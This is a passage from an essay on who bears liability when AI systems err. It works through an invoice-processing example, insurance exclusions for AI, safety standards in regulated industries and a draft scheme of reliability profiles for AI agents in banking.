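A third answer is to let the injured person claim the full amount from either firm and leave the firms to divide it afterwards. The EU's new Directive does this for the harm it covers. The injured person then doesn't have to find out whether a bad prompt or a bad model caused the harm. The firms are better placed to work that out because they have the records.

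*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, and assigns liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. Under that rule, a contract naming the deployer as the system's owner would not by itself make the deployer liable for layers it can't control. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law applies a related rule to discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

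Relative fault is hard to prove when several firms have worked on one system. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from the American "superfund" rules for cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. In the invoice case, to reduce their shares, the provider would have to produce its server logs, and the company its prompts and test results. This seems fairer than asking the company to prove what happened on machines it has never seen.

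Dividing losses also costs money. Most wrong invoices cost €40, and a dispute over which firm should pay would cost more. Recourse makes sense for large losses and for faults that affect many invoices at once, but one party should bear the full cost of small errors.

### The person who approved the output

Both firms can point out that a clerk approved the payment. The clerk had the invoice and the model's total on the same screen, knew that the model makes mistakes, and had the job of catching them. If nobody has to answer for a careless approval, people may approve everything. Courts already hold professionals responsible for checking a model's output, including the lawyers who cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Members of the public are in a different position, and the Munich court rejected Google's defence that users could check its summaries themselves.

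The best-known objection is in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another reading, which was misleading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the accident started with blocked filters, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with them.

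A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

The operators made mistakes in both cases, as Elish acknowledges, but she objects that attention stopped with them. She also describes a case in which the blame went to the manufacturer. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave at least six patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose, so they could not have known. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but she thinks one can influence the other.

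*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The hospital blames the nurse who failed to catch the error, while the provider disclaims responsibility for harm caused by how others use its model. AIhub adds that reviewers also prevent most failures, and the AI system gets the credit. If the invoice model is right on 99% of 10,000 invoices and the clerks correct 40 of its 100 errors, the company pays 99.4% correctly. A manager who sees only the 99.4% may conclude that the model needs fewer clerks.

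A clerk can fairly be held responsible for an approval only if they had enough information, time and authority to refuse it. The company allows €2 per invoice, which pays for four minutes of a clerk's time at €30 an hour. If the company sets a quota that leaves 30 seconds, and a clerk misses a credit note labelled in small type, the company should answer for the quota. If the clerk had four minutes and approved the payment without opening the scan, the clerk is partly to blame. Even then, the clerk can't repay €75,600, so the employer has to bear the loss.

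### Four invoice errors

The cause of an invoice error affects who could have prevented it and who knew of the risk, but makes little difference to who profits or who can pay.

| Error | Who could have prevented it | Who knew of the risk | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction: the prompt asks for "the total" and the model returns the amount due after a deposit | The company, with a clearer prompt | The company's bookkeepers | The company |
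| Error within the known failure rate: €84,000 instead of €8,400 | The company, by holding unusual payments; the provider, by improving the model | Both | The company, unless it has paid for more protection |
| Unannounced model change: the error rate rises from 1% to 3% | The provider, by giving notice or keeping the old version | The provider | The provider |
| Server fault: corrupted outputs for nine days | The provider; the company's checks would catch some of them | The provider, once it finds the fault | The provider, up to a cap |

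The arguments mostly lead to the same conclusion about the ambiguous instruction. No model can apply a company's accounting rules unless somebody states them, although a supporter of provider liability could say that a good model should have flagged the two amounts. A clerk would probably approve the figure too, because it is printed on the page.

People disagree about who should pay for errors within the model's known failure rate. Supporters of strict liability would make the provider pay, because it earns money from the model and could improve it. But the company using the model tested it, accepted about 100 errors a month, and kept the savings. If the provider had to pay for those errors, it would probably raise its price to match, so the company would still pay for them, plus the cost of handling the claims. This reasoning doesn't apply to outsiders. A patient who gets ten times the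 intended dose never agreed to any error rate, so someone in the chain has to compensate the patient, whatever the firms have agreed between themselves.

The case against making the deployer bear the loss is strongest when the provider changes the model without notice. If a change raises the error rate from 1% to 3%, the company gets 200 more wrong invoices and loses €8,000 more each month. If clerks check 100 random invoices a month and the company investigates at three or more errors, it will miss the change in the first month about 42% of the time. Facchini found no stability guarantee in any of the contracts he examined, which weakens the reply that the company chose a provider that reserves the right to make changes. A deployer can therefore stay accountable for a test result while the provider controls whether it still holds.

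Rechecking the 3,000 invoices from the nine days of the server fault would cost the company €6,000, but a refund of the provider's fees for them would cover only €30. Unlimited liability would be hard on the provider, because 50,000 such customers would have claims of €300 million from one fault. A reasonable compromise is to cap liability well above the fees and require the provider to tell customers which requests went through the faulty servers, since only the provider can identify them. If 5% of the company's invoices did, it would have to recheck only 150, for €300.

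### What insurers will cover

A deployer could accept the responsibility and insure against large losses, but in 2026 insurers were narrowing what they cover. Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI errors because no clause excluded them. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are replacing this "silent" cover with explicit terms, which exclude AI errors more often than they cover them.

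ISO, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, has written three optional exclusions for general liability policies (Insurance Journal, 2026). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The maker of the prescription program could therefore lose its cover for the patient's kidney injury.

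These exclusions would make little difference to the invoice error, because general liability policies seldom cover purely financial losses. A software firm whose customers overpaid would claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers clients' losses from mistakes in professional work. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies. It applies to using or developing AI, and even to failing to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. A firm with this exclusion would probably have to pay its customers' claims itself.

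It is unclear how widely insurers will use AI exclusions. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that American regulators had approved over 41% of the filings for them and rejected fewer than 1%. It also notes that the definitions don't distinguish a firm's own AI from a service it buys. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will cover AI risks for an extra premium. As of July 2026, no leading court case had shown how judges would read the exclusions.

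Insurers have good reasons for caution. The actuary James Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents leave a thin audit trail and behave nondeterministically, which makes the risk hard to price. Hosted models add the danger of common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many customers at once. An insurer can cover 100 warehouses against fire because they seldom burn on the same day, but if it covers 100 software firms that use the same model, one bad update could lead all of them to claim. At €3.78 million each, as in the earlier example, the claims would total €378 million. A company that relies on insurance should therefore ask its insurer for explicit cover of financial losses caused by a third party's model.

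### What regulated industries require

Banks and makers of medical devices and aircraft have long used components whose inner workings they can't fully check. Under the rules and guidance for these industries, the company that uses a component is responsible for justifying its reliance on it.

| Rules | What the user documents | What the user tests | What the user monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, for medical device software | The component's maker and exact version, what it must do, and the hardware and software it needs | Whether the device works with it, and whether measures against its failures work | Published lists of its known faults, and every update |
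| DO-178C, for aircraft software | Requirements traced to code and tests, with gaps in older records filled | Every requirement and, for dangerous functions, the structure of the code | Problem reports, and any change of aircraft, use or development tools |
| US guidance for banks, April 2026 | The vendor model's design, data and limitations, and the bank's own adjustments | Performance, normally before first use | Whether outputs still match outcomes and the model still suits its purpose |

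The medical standard, which dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015, calls such a component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. This means third-party or older software that the manufacturer uses but did not create under its own process (IntuitionLabs, 2025). The manufacturer doesn't have to read the source code, but it has to work out how the component could contribute to an injury and guard against that.

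The maker of the prescription program could do part of this with a hosted model. It could state the error rate it needs, test the model on real prescriptions and record the pinned version. It could not fully describe the provider's hardware, which changes, and no provider publishes a complete list of the handwriting its model misreads. An update could also arrive before the maker had assessed it. The best solution would be a separate, ordinary program that rejects any dose outside the safe range for the drug and patient. Such outside protections affect how the software's danger is classified under the standard. But a wrong dose within the safe range would still pass, so a pharmacist would have to read the prescription as well.

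DO-178C is much stricter. It sorts software into five levels according to what a failure could do to the aircraft. At the highest level, tests must show that each condition in the code can independently change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. An applicant can reuse previously developed software, but must assess whether the new aircraft or use invalidates the old evidence and supply whatever is missing. A record of safe service can help if changes to the software were controlled, the conditions were similar and somebody reliably collected reports of problems. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) explains that, under aviation's hardware guidance, applicants can similarly count older hardware's service record as evidence if the new function, usage and environment don't undermine the original assurance.

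A hosted model could not meet these requirements for a safety-critical function, because it has no detailed requirements to trace to its weights. Its service record would also lose much of its value whenever the provider changed the model. A model could perform tasks at the lowest level, where a failure has no effect on safety, such as recommending films to passengers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. That safety record still depends on sound requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software correctly implemented dangerous requirements.

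The guidance for banks fits the payments company best. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, recognises that a vendor may not reveal its code, data or methods. A bank should still understand the vendor's model, have somebody validate it and monitor its results. If theoretical assessment is impractical, the bank can compare the model with others or use interpretability measures.

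A company could test and monitor a hosted model in this way with samples that clerks have read. It would have more trouble understanding the model's design and training data, since it knows only what the provider publishes. But the guidance does not cover such models, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not binding, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

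### Reliability profiles for AI agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft circulated for comment in September 2026, tries to fill this gap. Its first author, Mike Hsu, is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank supervisors. The draft proposes that a bank write a profile for each AI agent it uses. In the profile, the bank would state how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls surround it, and claim that the agent is reliable within those limits.

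For the payments program, the claim might be that it reliably reads invoices in euros from registered suppliers and pays them without approval, up to three times the supplier's usual amount. It passes doubtful invoices to a clerk and may not add a supplier or change a bank account. The profile would also list what the claim doesn't cover, such as credit notes or invoices in other currencies. Anyone could then disprove the claim by finding, for example, a payment above the limit that no clerk had approved.

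The evidence comes in three levels. At the first, the bank compiles the profile from its documents and settings without running the agent. At the second, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest level among the four parts of the claim.

The draft also gives reviewers some protection from being blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch. A bank can't claim that people control an agent just because its software requires their approval. The logs have to show that reviewers take time, and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they approve everything by reflex, the profile must rate the agent as more independent than the bank intended. A clerk who had 30 seconds per invoice could use such a record to help show that the company had never provided a real check. The draft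 acknowledges that employers could misuse these logs to punish staff, and asks for safeguards.

Responsibility remains mostly with the deployer. A named owner signs the profile, and a vendor's test results can support the claim but can't replace the deployer's own evidence. In the draft's example, a bank uses an agent to handle problem payments. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

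This works only if the bank knows about the new version. After an unannounced change, the profile would still look valid even though its evidence was about a different model. Some risk remains between tests, according to the draft, which suggests that profiles could expire after a fixed number of days unless the bank renews them with fresh evidence. Its sample profiles last at most a month. Checking 300 new invoices for each monthly renewal would cost the payments company €600 a month. The draft reports no trials, and its first planned step is to find out whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.
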